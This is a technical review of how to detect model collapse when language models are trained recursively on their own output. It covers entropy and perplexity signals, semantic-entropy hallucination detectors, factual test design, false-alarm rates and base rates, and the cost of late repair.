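Entropy can fall a long way with little loss of accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated the cycle five times. Average next-token entropy on the generated answers fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions went from 57.3% to 56.7%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

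Accuracy nonetheless fell from 86.7% to 80% (from 104 correct answers out of 120 to 96) on the fifth of the questions where the model's confidence was highest. Sumit and colleagues had planned to test whether calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) deteriorates before accuracy does. Overall accuracy did not deteriorate in any run, so the experiment could not measure any lead time.

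Most of the fall in entropy came from training on each answer twice, and top-p truncation accounted for the rest. With a single pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, though only one run tested this combination. The size of an entropy drop can therefore depend more on the training setup than on how factually accurate the model remains.

The opposite happened with medical text, where the facts deteriorated while a standard signal looked healthy. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a fresh copy of the original model in each generation, using only notes written by the previous generation's model. With Qwen3-8B and notes on glaucoma patients, the number of distinct words rose from 11,195 to 37,456 over four generations. Meanwhile, the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5%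 rarer as irrelevant words replaced them.

In another of their experiments, vocabulary and accuracy fell together. A model that wrote reports on chest X-rays, always with the real X-rays as input, went from 8,186 distinct words to 94. Its rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The model mostly left abnormalities out instead of inventing them, so a test that looks only for false statements would miss much of this damage.

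Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, included a necessary control, a model trained repeatedly on human answers. They ran both the recursive training and the control for three generations after the first, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the three-billion-parameter model, the share of diseases and chemicals in the answers that also appeared in the source text fell by 24 percentage points under recursive training and rose by nearly 9 points in the control. The measured repetition rate hardly changed in either, but the sampler blocked any three-token sequence from occurring twice, so the rate had little room to rise.

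For the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, a comparison by perplexity alone would have favored the run that drifted further from its sources. Perplexity rose by 11.9 in the human control and by 9.8 in the recursive run, although source support improved in the control and fell by 16 points in the recursive run. Source support is only an indirect measure of truth, since a disease missing from the source text may still belong in a correct answer.

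### Why counts and averages miss facts

Suppose a text mentions Austen and Dickens 50 times each, and someone swaps the two names throughout. Many of its statements about them are now false. Each name still occurs 50 times, so word-frequency entropy, richness and maximum token frequency don't change. Distinct-n doesn't change either, because every repeated sequence is still repeated. Next-token entropy can't detect the swap either, because exchanging the two names' probabilities leaves it unchanged.

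Reference perplexity can rise when a model replaces right names with wrong ones, since human text contains the right names. But because it averages over all tokens, wrong facts may have little effect on it, as with the loss of rare words. If a model has a perplexity of 20 on a 1,000-token text and the probability of each of ten fact-bearing tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.1, perplexity rises only to 20.44. On those ten tokens alone, it rises from 1.1 to 10, which is one reason to score facts separately.

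*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this dilution for a transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, that must copy a string of zeros and ones. If the transformer copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string with complete certainty, it copies some other strings wrongly even though its perplexity on them approaches 1, the best possible value. For example, the string might be 999 zeros followed by a single one. If the model is certain of every zero but gives the final digit a probability of 0.001, it gets the string wrong with a perplexity of 1.007.

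Averaging isn't the only difficulty, because perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. For a series of yes/no questions that a model answers with the same confidence c and an accuracy of a, Veličković and colleagues use

ln(perplexity) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a perplexity of 2.20. If its accuracy drops to 70% and its confidence to 0.70, perplexity improves to 1.84 because its confidence now matches its accuracy. Even a perplexity computed only on factual answers would therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy.

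### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

Some methods do use a model's own uncertainty to find false statements. The best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic problems. It works in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
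2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a certain bridge opened. In various wordings, it answers 1874 four times, 1878 three times and 1881 three times. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.57 bits. If all ten answers gave the same year in different sentences, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over exact wordings would be high.

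Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy over wordings scored 0.691. Uncertainty therefore helps predict whether an answer is right, but measuring it over wordings instead of meanings loses much of this information. Even semantic entropy rates the wrong answer as less uncertain than the right one in about a fifth of such pairs.

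The result also varies between models. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026), semantic entropy scored 0.691 on a three-billion-parameter Llama, the worst of four detectors, and 0.892 on a Qwen model of the same size, the best of the four. Each model gave at most 12 right answers out of 200, so these scores are imprecise, but they give no reason to assume that a detector will perform as well on a different model.

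### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy detects answers that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues state that it doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data were wrong. Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* and found that about 12% of its false answers were identical ten times in a row, so their semantic entropy was zero, the same as for a correct answer the model gives every time.

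Recursive training could turn varying errors into consistent ones. Suppose the bridge opened in 1881, the three dates differ in a single token, and each generation learns exactly the distribution that the previous one produces at temperature 0.5. The most common answer, 1874, rises from 40% to 98% in four rounds, and semantic entropy falls from 1.57 to 0.16 bits. The model goes from being wrong most of the time to being wrong almost always, but the detector that would have flagged the question at generation 0 no longer flags it. Li and colleagues improved detection by fine-tuning models to vary their answers, which is roughly the reverse of this process.

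Errors can also become consistent within a single response. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models and compared the first false claim with the false claims immediately after it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. Once a false statement is in the context, the model can continue from it with confidence. *ForTIFAI* (2025), which proposes a training method to delay collapse, describes the same problem in recursive training. The model can't remove a wrong token, so it continues with false but coherent text, which can become training text.

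*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer approach, which trains small classifiers, called probes, to recognise invented names, dates and citations from the model's internal activations. On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best probe scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. The probes learn from answers that another model has checked against the web, so they have an outside source of truth that entropy lacks. But recursive training changes the activations, so a probe trained on generation 0 might gradually stop working.

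None of these detector studies tested a recursively trained model. The nearest evidence comes from Sumit and colleagues, who measured how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.711 before five rounds of training on its own output and 0.704 afterward, so confidence was still modestly informative overall, although the most confident answers became less reliable. The study covered only one model and multiple-choice questions. A detector used over more rounds would need continued checks against questions with known answers.

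### Building a factual test set

The questions should cover both common and rare facts, in separate groups, because an average dominated by common facts would hide the loss of rare ones. One way to sort the questions is by how many documents in a large human-written corpus mention both the subject and the answer. In the radiology reports that He and colleagues studied, later models still mentioned pneumonia, but masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample by generation 4. The set should also include subjects outside the domain of the training prompts, and nobody should use the test questions to select training text.

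Scoring later models only on the questions that generation 0 got right exaggerates the loss, because some of those right answers were lucky guesses. Suppose generation 0 knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting 15 more right. If it retook the test with fresh guesses, it would be expected to repeat only about 44 of its 55 right answers, although it had forgotten nothing. Comparing later models with a parallel model trained on human text shows how much of an apparent loss comes from guessing or from fine-tuning itself.

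Testing each fact requires several prompt formats, including at least one open-ended question. Counting a fact as known if any format produces the right answer is too generous for multiple choice, because guessing across three formats with four options each gives at least one right answer 58% of the time. A stricter method is to present the options in four different orders, with the right answer in each position once, and require a right answer every time. Random guessing has a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test. The same data also reveal answer-option bias, because a model that always picks the third position gets exactly one of the four right. Reporting the share of responses that follow the requested format in a separate column helps distinguish a failure to follow instructions from a loss of factual knowledge.

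Sampling about ten answers to each open question shows which wrong answers vary and which repeat. The share of errors that are identical in every sample is worth tracking because a rise means semantic entropy is becoming less able to detect errors.

Measuring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, if half the answers average 0.95 confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half average 0.60 confidence and 55% accuracy, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.10. This number can hide a change if the model was badly overconfident from the start. The Qwen model that Sumit and colleagues used had an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573 before any recursive training, so its confidence had almost no room to rise.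 They rescaled generation 0's confidence to match its accuracy, then applied the same rescaling to later generations, which made the drift in calibration visible. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers is a simple additional measure that needs no rescaling.

The marking also needs to be checked. Mittal and Mittal found that a common automatic marker, which compares the words in a response with those in the reference answers, gave two small models about 60% accuracy on a difficult set of questions. They judged this implausibly high, and all four of their error detectors performed close to chance against those marks. Negation can also cause marking errors. In one experiment by He and colleagues, 95% of the final X-ray reports counted as detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and 95% also counted as normal. This could happen if the count included phrases such as "no pneumothorax".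 A person should therefore mark a random sample from every generation, including long responses and responses that list several options, and compare the results with the automatic marks.

A test of 100 questions is too small to detect a gradual decline. At an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and narrowing it to 3 points takes more than 1,000 questions. Asking every generation the same questions can make smaller declines detectable. If a new generation loses 60 of 1,000 questions that its predecessor got right and gains 30, the net loss is 3 points, which could be due to chance if only the overall scores are compared. But if the 90 changes were random, they should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about twice in 1,000 trials.

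## Setting an alarm and counting false alarms

Any signal can serve as an alarm once it has a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the alarm misses collapses, and if it is too loose, the alarm goes off during ordinary training. How far to trust an alarm also depends on how often runs of that kind collapse, which the signal can't measure.

### How often an alarm is right

The detection rate is the share of collapsing runs that trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that trigger it, and the base rate is the share of all runs that collapse.

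Suppose an alarm has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 2% of runs collapse. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 collapse, and 16 of those trigger the alarm. Of the 980 healthy runs, 49 trigger it too. Only 16 of the 65 alarms are right, or about a quarter. With detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of alarms that are right is

db / (db + f(1 − b)).

The same alarm can be almost useless or almost always right, depending on the base rate.

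| Base rate | Alarms that are right | Runs without an alarm that collapse anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 80% |

The last column matters when judging a claim that a model is healthy. If collapse is rare among runs of that kind, it is even rarer among those without an alarm, but if nearly all of them collapse, a run without an alarm probably will too.

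Checking a run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the example, about 393 of the 980 healthy runs would then trigger the alarm. Even if the alarm caught all 20 collapses, only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% over ten independent checks, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

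Checks on successive generations are rarely independent, because each model inherits changes from the last. Requiring two crossings in a row would reduce the 40% to about 2% if the checks were independent. It prevents far fewer false alarms when a healthy model gradually drifts past the threshold and stays there.

Many studies instead report AUROC, which here is the chance that a collapsing run scores higher than a healthy one. It summarises all thresholds and ignores the base rate, so a high value can be misleading. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the alarm in the example has an AUROC of 0.96, yet at a base rate of 2%, three quarters of its alarms are false.

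### Alarm rules on GPT-2 and Pythia

Srivastava tested several alarm rules on 95 recursive runs of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m that all reached at least twice their starting perplexity on a held-out novel. The simplest rule triggers an alarm when richness or min-entropy changes by more than one bit. A one-bit change means that the number of distinct words, or the share of the most common word, has halved or doubled.

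A second rule also goes off when richness and min-entropy move in opposite directions and both change by more than 0.20 bits. A third rule works the same way but has no minimum change. The comparison runs used models that never trained and models that trained only on human text. In a follow-up with new random seeds, Srivastava fixed the rules in advance and gave the human-text models exactly as many training updates as the recursive ones.

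| Runs that trigger the alarm | One-bit change | One-bit change or opposite signs | The same, with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 92 of 95 | 95 of 95 | 95 of 95 |
| Never trained | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Human text | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Follow-up: degraded | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Follow-up: never trained | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Follow-up: human text | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

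The opposite-signs rule flags every degraded run, but it also flags every model trained on human text. In the first three of those models, richness fell by 0.64 bits (36% fewer distinct words) and min-entropy rose by 0.43 bits, even though perplexity improved. The one-bit rule avoids these false alarms but misses two of the five degraded runs in the follow-up.

Eight human-text runs without a false alarm are only limited evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 31% per run, all eight would still pass without an alarm about 5% of the time.

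An earlier test on Pythia shows that a threshold can transfer badly. Srivastava finalized a detector before the test, then struggled to produce any healthy recursive runs. Every model degraded when trained on generated text alone, and still did when 25% to 75% of the text was human. Srivastava obtained six healthy runs only after also lowering the learning rate.

The detector ranked all six healthy runs below the six degraded ones, for an AUROC of 1. But the thresholds were misplaced, so the detector wrongly flagged three of the healthy runs and the one-bit rules flagged five or six. The perfect ranking is also hard to interpret, because the two groups were trained with different recipes.

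### What a high AUROC can measure

The largest change in richness or min-entropy during a run separates the 95 degraded runs from their nine comparison runs with an AUROC of 0.994. But six of the nine comparison models never trained, so comparing against them only tests whether the score can tell a model that changed from one that didn't. The score also ranked nearly all the degraded runs above the other three, which trained on human text, but three runs are too few to represent the variety of healthy training.

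Srivastava also built a larger test from 660 generated texts in 16 settings, which varied the model, language and sampler. A text counted as degraded if the model's perplexity had at least doubled. In each round, Srivastava fitted the detector to all the settings but one and scored it on the one left out. Two settings contained only degraded or only undegraded texts, so the averages cover the other 14.

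| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two text measures, chosen again for each test | 0.897 |
| Generation number | 0.908 |
| Collision entropy and distinct-2, the best-scoring of 15 possible pairs | 0.963 |
| Size of the change in richness | 0.970 |

The generation number can serve as a detector without any analysis of the text. It does well because damage builds up, so a text from generation 8 is more likely to come from a degraded model than one from generation 1. Any proposed detector should have to outperform it. The automatically selected pair of measures did not outperform it, even though the candidates included the entropies and counts of word pairs.

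Richness did best when only the size of its change counted, not the direction. When Srivastava used the direction that worked in the other settings, its average score dropped to 0.818. It scored 0.000 for GPT-2 trained at a temperature of 2, ranking every degraded text on the wrong side, because vocabulary grew as the model got worse. In a stricter test that left out whole model families, the size of the richness change averaged 0.908, compared with 0.855 for the generation number.

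Pooling runs from different samplers can also inflate the result. In 15 later Pythia runs with a single training recipe, the larger of the changes in richness and collision entropy had an AUROC of 0.944. It ranked the runs correctly in all 30 comparisons between different samplers, but in only four of the six between runs with the same sampler. The same-sampler comparisons are the relevant ones for someone who always uses one sampler, and six are too few to show how well the measure works.

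### Tests in which everything collapses

Srivastava measured lead time on 75 GPT-2 runs. The opposite-signs rule raised an alarm in all of them, at a median of one generation before perplexity doubled. The timing ranged from three generations before the doubling to one generation after. An alarm triggered only by a one-bit fall in collision entropy went off in 33 runs, at a median of one generation too late. All 75 runs degraded, so a false-alarm rate can't be estimated from them.

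Ecologists have studied what happens when researchers test warning signs only on known collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that recover from small losses but die out below a critical size. They held conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the populations towards a tipping point, but 266 of them died out by chance. (The paper gives the total as both 20,000 and 1,000.)

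They then examined only the period before each of these collapses. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise, as theory predicts for a system near a tipping point. This happened because a population had to suffer several losses in quick succession to cross the critical size, and those losses made its last measurements unusually spread out and similar to the ones just before and after them. A study of past collapses would have counted these rises as successful warnings of a change in conditions, even though conditions had not changed.

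The damage in recursive training usually has a known cause, so this mechanism may matter less there. The selection problem remains, but researchers can avoid it by repeating experiments and analysing every run, including those that do not collapse.

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings object that proposed warning methods rarely come with error rates. To estimate these rates, they fit two models to the same data, one stable and one slowly deteriorating, and simulate 500 series from each. They then compute the warning sign on both sets, which gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for every threshold. They find that common warning signs can have high error rates even under favourable assumptions.

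Mullett tested detectors on financial markets and a simulated film recommender, requiring each to raise alarms on between 3% and 7% of control cases, a range set in advance. No detector met this requirement on either dataset, including Mullett's own, which never raised an alarm. On the market data, an alarm based on autocorrelation flagged 5 of 38 controls but only 1 of 16 crises.

The lower limit of 3% on false alarms makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. The closest of 105 configurations on the recommender data flagged 11% of collapses and 1.4% of controls, so it carried some information but failed because it raised too few false alarms. Mullett left the equivalent test on language models for later work, so the result is a reason for caution about general-purpose warning signs but doesn't measure how well they work on recursive training.

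### Healthy training that lowers entropy

A healthy comparison group has to include the kinds of training people do in practice, many of which reduce entropy or variety, either on purpose or as a side effect. Adapting a model to one subject is the clearest example. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains that entropy generally falls when a model trains to convergence, because the model matches its training data more closely and moves probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

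Instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests, can have a larger effect. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, through three stages of training. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers and measured the average difference in meaning between them. The table shows changes as percentages of the untuned model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

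| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

During the same training, the Think version's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 56% to 93%. An automatic judge preferred both versions' stories to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time. An alarm for falling semantic diversity would therefore have gone off during a successful training run.

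On story prompts, the Think version's responses became more alike in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (one measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80), so an alarm for shrinking vocabulary would probably not have gone off.

Whether such a model is healthy depends on its use. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. On questions about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity. That loss matters to someone who wants a range of opinions, but not to someone who wants reliable arithmetic.

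Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, for instance solutions that a program can verify. Entropy often falls as the model learns to favour rewarded answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance rises as entropy falls in this kind of training, and quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is average next-token entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. When a is positive, every drop in entropy goes with a gain in performance, but the gains shrink. Reducing H from 2 to 1 adds 4.7a, and reducing it from 1 to 0 adds only 1.7a. At zero entropy, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a, and the model no longer tries alternatives that could lead to something better.

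A steep fall in entropy can also be harmful in reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) warns that very low entropy can make a model settle on a mediocre strategy too early. It also finds that how entropy changes during training depends on the variety of the training data and on settings such as the limit on how far one update can move the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

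Some methods deliberately lower entropy. *PEAR* (2025) cites work in which negative entropy is the only reward, so a fall in entropy means that training is working as intended. A threshold at half the starting entropy can't distinguish an intended fall from collapse without a second measure, such as reward on new problems or accuracy on a fixed test.

### How common collapse is in larger models

The base rate of collapse depends first on how collapse is defined. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) count a model as collapsed if enlarging its training set eventually stops improving it. In the regression problems they analyse, synthetic data can cause this even when it is only 1% of the training set. By that definition, much ordinary training on recent web text might count as collapse.

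*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on larger models. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds, each on one billion tokens generated by the current model. The prompts were empty or contained 3 or 64 tokens from the original training data. The benchmark score averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

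| Model | Prompt length | Reference perplexity, start to round 3 | Benchmark score, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 11.04 → 11.84 (+7%) | 59.9 → 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 11.04 → 11.99 (+9%) | 59.9 → 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 | 11.04 → 12.01 (+9%) | 59.9 → 59.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 9.61 → 10.24 (+7%) | 65.3 → 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 | 9.61 → 10.07 (+5%) | 65.3 → 63.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 9.61 → 10.12 (+5%) | 65.3 → 63.6 |

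Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse. By Srivastava's criterion of doubled perplexity, none of the six runs collapsed. The base rate of collapse in these runs is therefore 100% or 0%, depending on the definition. At the fastest of these rates of increase, perplexity would double in about 25 rounds, although three rounds are a weak basis for that projection.

The losses are small but probably real, because a control run improved. Training the 7B model on a billion tokens of mostly human text from OLMo-2's own later training corpus lowered perplexity from 11.43 to 11.10, while training it on the same amount of generated text raised perplexity to 11.75. (The starting value differs from the one above, so only values within each set can be safely compared.) The final perplexity on generated text is 3% above the starting value but 6% above the control, so comparing against a control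 makes a slow decline easier to detect.

Diversity would have been a poor alarm in these runs, because Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between benchmark scores and how much the generated texts differed in meaning. GPT-4o's preferences followed the decline better. It compared samples of generated text with samples of the original corpus. For the 7B model with 64-token prompts, it preferred the generated sample 19% of the time in round 1 and 13% in round 3.

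*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, introduces collapsebench, software that automates the cycle of generating text, selecting it and training on it. In continued pretraining, they found that accuracy dropped consistently over repeated rounds when most of the data was synthetic. Realistic selection of the generated text reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Estimating false alarms requires comparable healthy and degraded runs, which a shared tool like this could eventually supply.

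A single round is less risky. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that large-scale training on rephrased text mixed with natural text need not worsen validation results, although generated textbooks did produce some of the patterns of collapse. Over many rounds, *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed the usual contrast between replacing and accumulating data, and found a slow decline when each model trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. (The sampling fault described earlier affects part of its language-model data.)

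These experiments suggest that a single base rate of collapse for all training would be meaningless. They don't give a rate for commercial training either, because the researchers chose the conditions. Someone who replaces all human text with generated text for many rounds should expect damage whether or not an alarm goes off, while someone who adds one batch of generated text to a large human corpus should expect most alarms to be false.

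### Setting a threshold from healthy runs

1. Define damage before running anything, including the cutoff and the reference texts, since the choice of book can change which runs count as degraded.

2. Produce healthy runs with the same starting model, learning rate and number of updates as the planned loop. Some should train on human text only. Others should run the loop itself with the intended decoder and enough human text to keep damage below the cutoff, because the decoder shapes what each generation learns. If the loop stays healthy only at a lower learning rate, as with Pythia, those runs can't set the threshold for the original recipe.

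3. Score every generation of each healthy run with the same measurement sampler and the same number of words. Then record the largest change that each run reaches over its full planned length. Using one number per run builds the effect of repeated checks into the threshold.

4. With 19 healthy runs, set the threshold at the highest of the 19 numbers. A new healthy run of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. With 99 runs, the fifth-highest number gives the same 5% rate and depends less on one unusual run.

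5. If several signals can trigger the alarm, use a few separate healthy runs to find the typical change in each. Divide each signal's change by that typical value and record the largest result for each run. Setting a separate 5% threshold for every signal would bring back the problem of multiple checks.

6. Test the finished rule on healthy runs that played no part in setting it. It takes 59 such runs without a single alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Few developers can afford that for a large model. Smaller models can help choose the signal, but their thresholds may not carry over. With only a few healthy runs, report the count itself, such as "no alarms in six runs", instead of a false-alarm rate of zero.

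7. Run the loop with the same decoder until it degrades, using several seeds, and measure the detection rate and lead time at the chosen threshold. If the alarm misses too many of these runs, try longer text samples or a different signal. Lowering the threshold will catch more of them but will also raise the false-alarm rate, so it requires a new test on healthy runs.

8. Calculate the share of alarms that would be right for a low and a high estimate of the base rate. At 80% detection and 5% false alarms, a base rate between 2% and 20% means that an alarm is right between a quarter and four fifths of the time. Repeat the calibration whenever the decoder, starting model, learning rate or amount of measured text changes.

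## Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the next round of training should be delayed, because it would train the model on any damaged text in the current output. The delay also gives time to check whether the alarm is real. Where collapse is rare, most alarms are false, so the checks that take the least work should come first.

1. Repeat the measurement. Generate new text from the same model with a separate random seed for each request, keeping the other sampler settings and the text length unchanged. If the score returns to normal, inspect the sampling code and the latest training batch, since the model may already have learned from text with the seed fault.

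2. Run the factual tests, even if the second measurement looks normal. A fall in entropy with steady accuracy may only mean that the model has specialised. A loss of facts needs a response whatever the entropy.

3. Compare the model with the last sound checkpoint, meaning the latest saved version that passed both the statistical and the factual checks. Use the same prompts and questions for both. If there are 15 checkpoints in between, testing the middle one and then halving the remaining range finds the start of the damage in four tests, provided the damage didn't reverse along the way.

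4. Change the data or roll back. If the output has narrowed but the facts are intact, more human text in the next round may be enough. If the model has lost facts, return to the last sound checkpoint and change the data as well, since the same loop would probably do the same damage again.

Zhang's GPT-2 run with 10% real text recovered without a change in procedure, so rolling back when it first crossed the alarm threshold would have been a mistake.

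### What a late alarm costs

Zhang also measured how hard it is to repair a model at different stages of collapse. Zhang took saved models from one collapsing TinyStories run and fine-tuned each on generated stories mixed with a small share of real ones. The table shows reference perplexity after the repair.

| Repaired from | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
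|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

Generation 8 ended with more than twice the perplexity of generation 4 on the smallest budget, but the starting generation hardly mattered on the largest. Larger budgets increased both the share of real text and the number of steps. If the batches were the same size, the middle budget used eight times as much real text as the smallest, and the largest used 80 times as much.

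The middle budget brought generation 8 to 61.3, about the level that the smallest budget reached from generations 2 and 4. In this run, a similar repair therefore took roughly eight times as much real text when it was delayed until generation 8. A developer with a large store of human writing could supply that much, but one with very little might only be able to recover by returning to an old checkpoint.

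Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 under every budget, and delaying repair made recovery worse only at generation 6. Zhang's entropy alarm typically came at generation 4, before that decline, but the repairs all come from a single run, in which the alarm may have come at a different generation.

Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of recovery. Zhang didn't test whether the repaired models regained any lost facts, or compare repair with restarting from generation 0. The "real" data was the original TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out, so the experiment measures a return to that dataset rather than to human writing.

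### Does entropy improve the response?

An alarm can also control training automatically. Zhang built a controller that reduces the synthetic fraction when entropy falls. It computes a "trust" value from the previous generation's entropy,

τ = (Hprevious / H₀)²,

and keeps it between 0.2 and 1. If entropy has fallen to 70% of its starting value, trust is 0.49. Assuming that the controller multiplies the planned synthetic fraction by trust, a planned 100% becomes 49%.

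On TinyStories, Zhang compared this controller with simpler rules. One rule used shuffled trust values, which broke the link between entropy and the response.

| Rule | Average synthetic fraction | Final reference perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.89 | About 190 million |
| Entropy-guided controller | 0.27 | 11.91 ± 0.10 |
| Shuffled trust values | 0.29 | 11.56 ± 1.13 |
| Constant fraction | 0.50 | 13.72 ± 0.09 |
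| Constant fraction | 0.27 | 10.94 ± 0.21 |

All four restricted rules prevented collapse. The shuffled version did about as well on average as the controller, though its results varied far more. The constant with the same average did better than both. In this experiment, the benefit came from using less synthetic text, and timing the reduction by entropy did not improve the average result.

Zhang replies that a developer starting a new run wouldn't know to use a constant synthetic fraction of 0.27, because that number came from the controller's own average. Zhang also argues that a controller could adapt if the quality of the data changed. The first point is fair, but a constant of 0.50 needs no hindsight, and it also prevented collapse while using nearly twice as much synthetic text. The second is plausible but untested, since the TinyStories environment didn't change. A direct test would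 lower the quality of the data partway through a run and compare the rules at equal synthetic fractions.

The controller also depends on a supply of real text. Its average synthetic fraction of 27% implies that the other 73% came from the original dataset, although Zhang says the controller needs no continued access to real text beyond a fixed set of examples for measuring entropy.

### What real text guarantees

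The theoretical case for keeping old data comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who analysed repeated linear regression, in which each new model fits a line to noisy predictions from earlier ones. Let E be the first model's expected error on real data. Under replacement, the error after n rounds of fitting is nE. Under accumulation it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. The reason is that the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point. Its noise moves the fitted line by 1/i as much, and the squared error by 1/i².

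A larger dataset alone doesn't stop the error from growing. Suppose developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each round, so that each model trains on as much data as it would if they had kept the old data. The error still grows without limit, though slowly.

| Data used | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, fixed size | 10E | 100E |
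| Replacement, growing size | About 2.9E | About 5.2E |
| Accumulation | 1.55E | 1.63E |

*Collapse or Thrive* gives a similar result for the spread of the data. If each round fits a bell curve to all the data so far and adds n new samples from it, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) times its original value. The long-run loss is 1.6% with 100 samples per round and 16% with ten. If each round's samples replace the earlier data instead, the variance falls to zero.

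These theorems bound average error or spread in simple models, but a model can stay within such a bound and still lose rare details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. Test error also kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. It did not rise in their language models, but the largest of these had only 125 million parameters.

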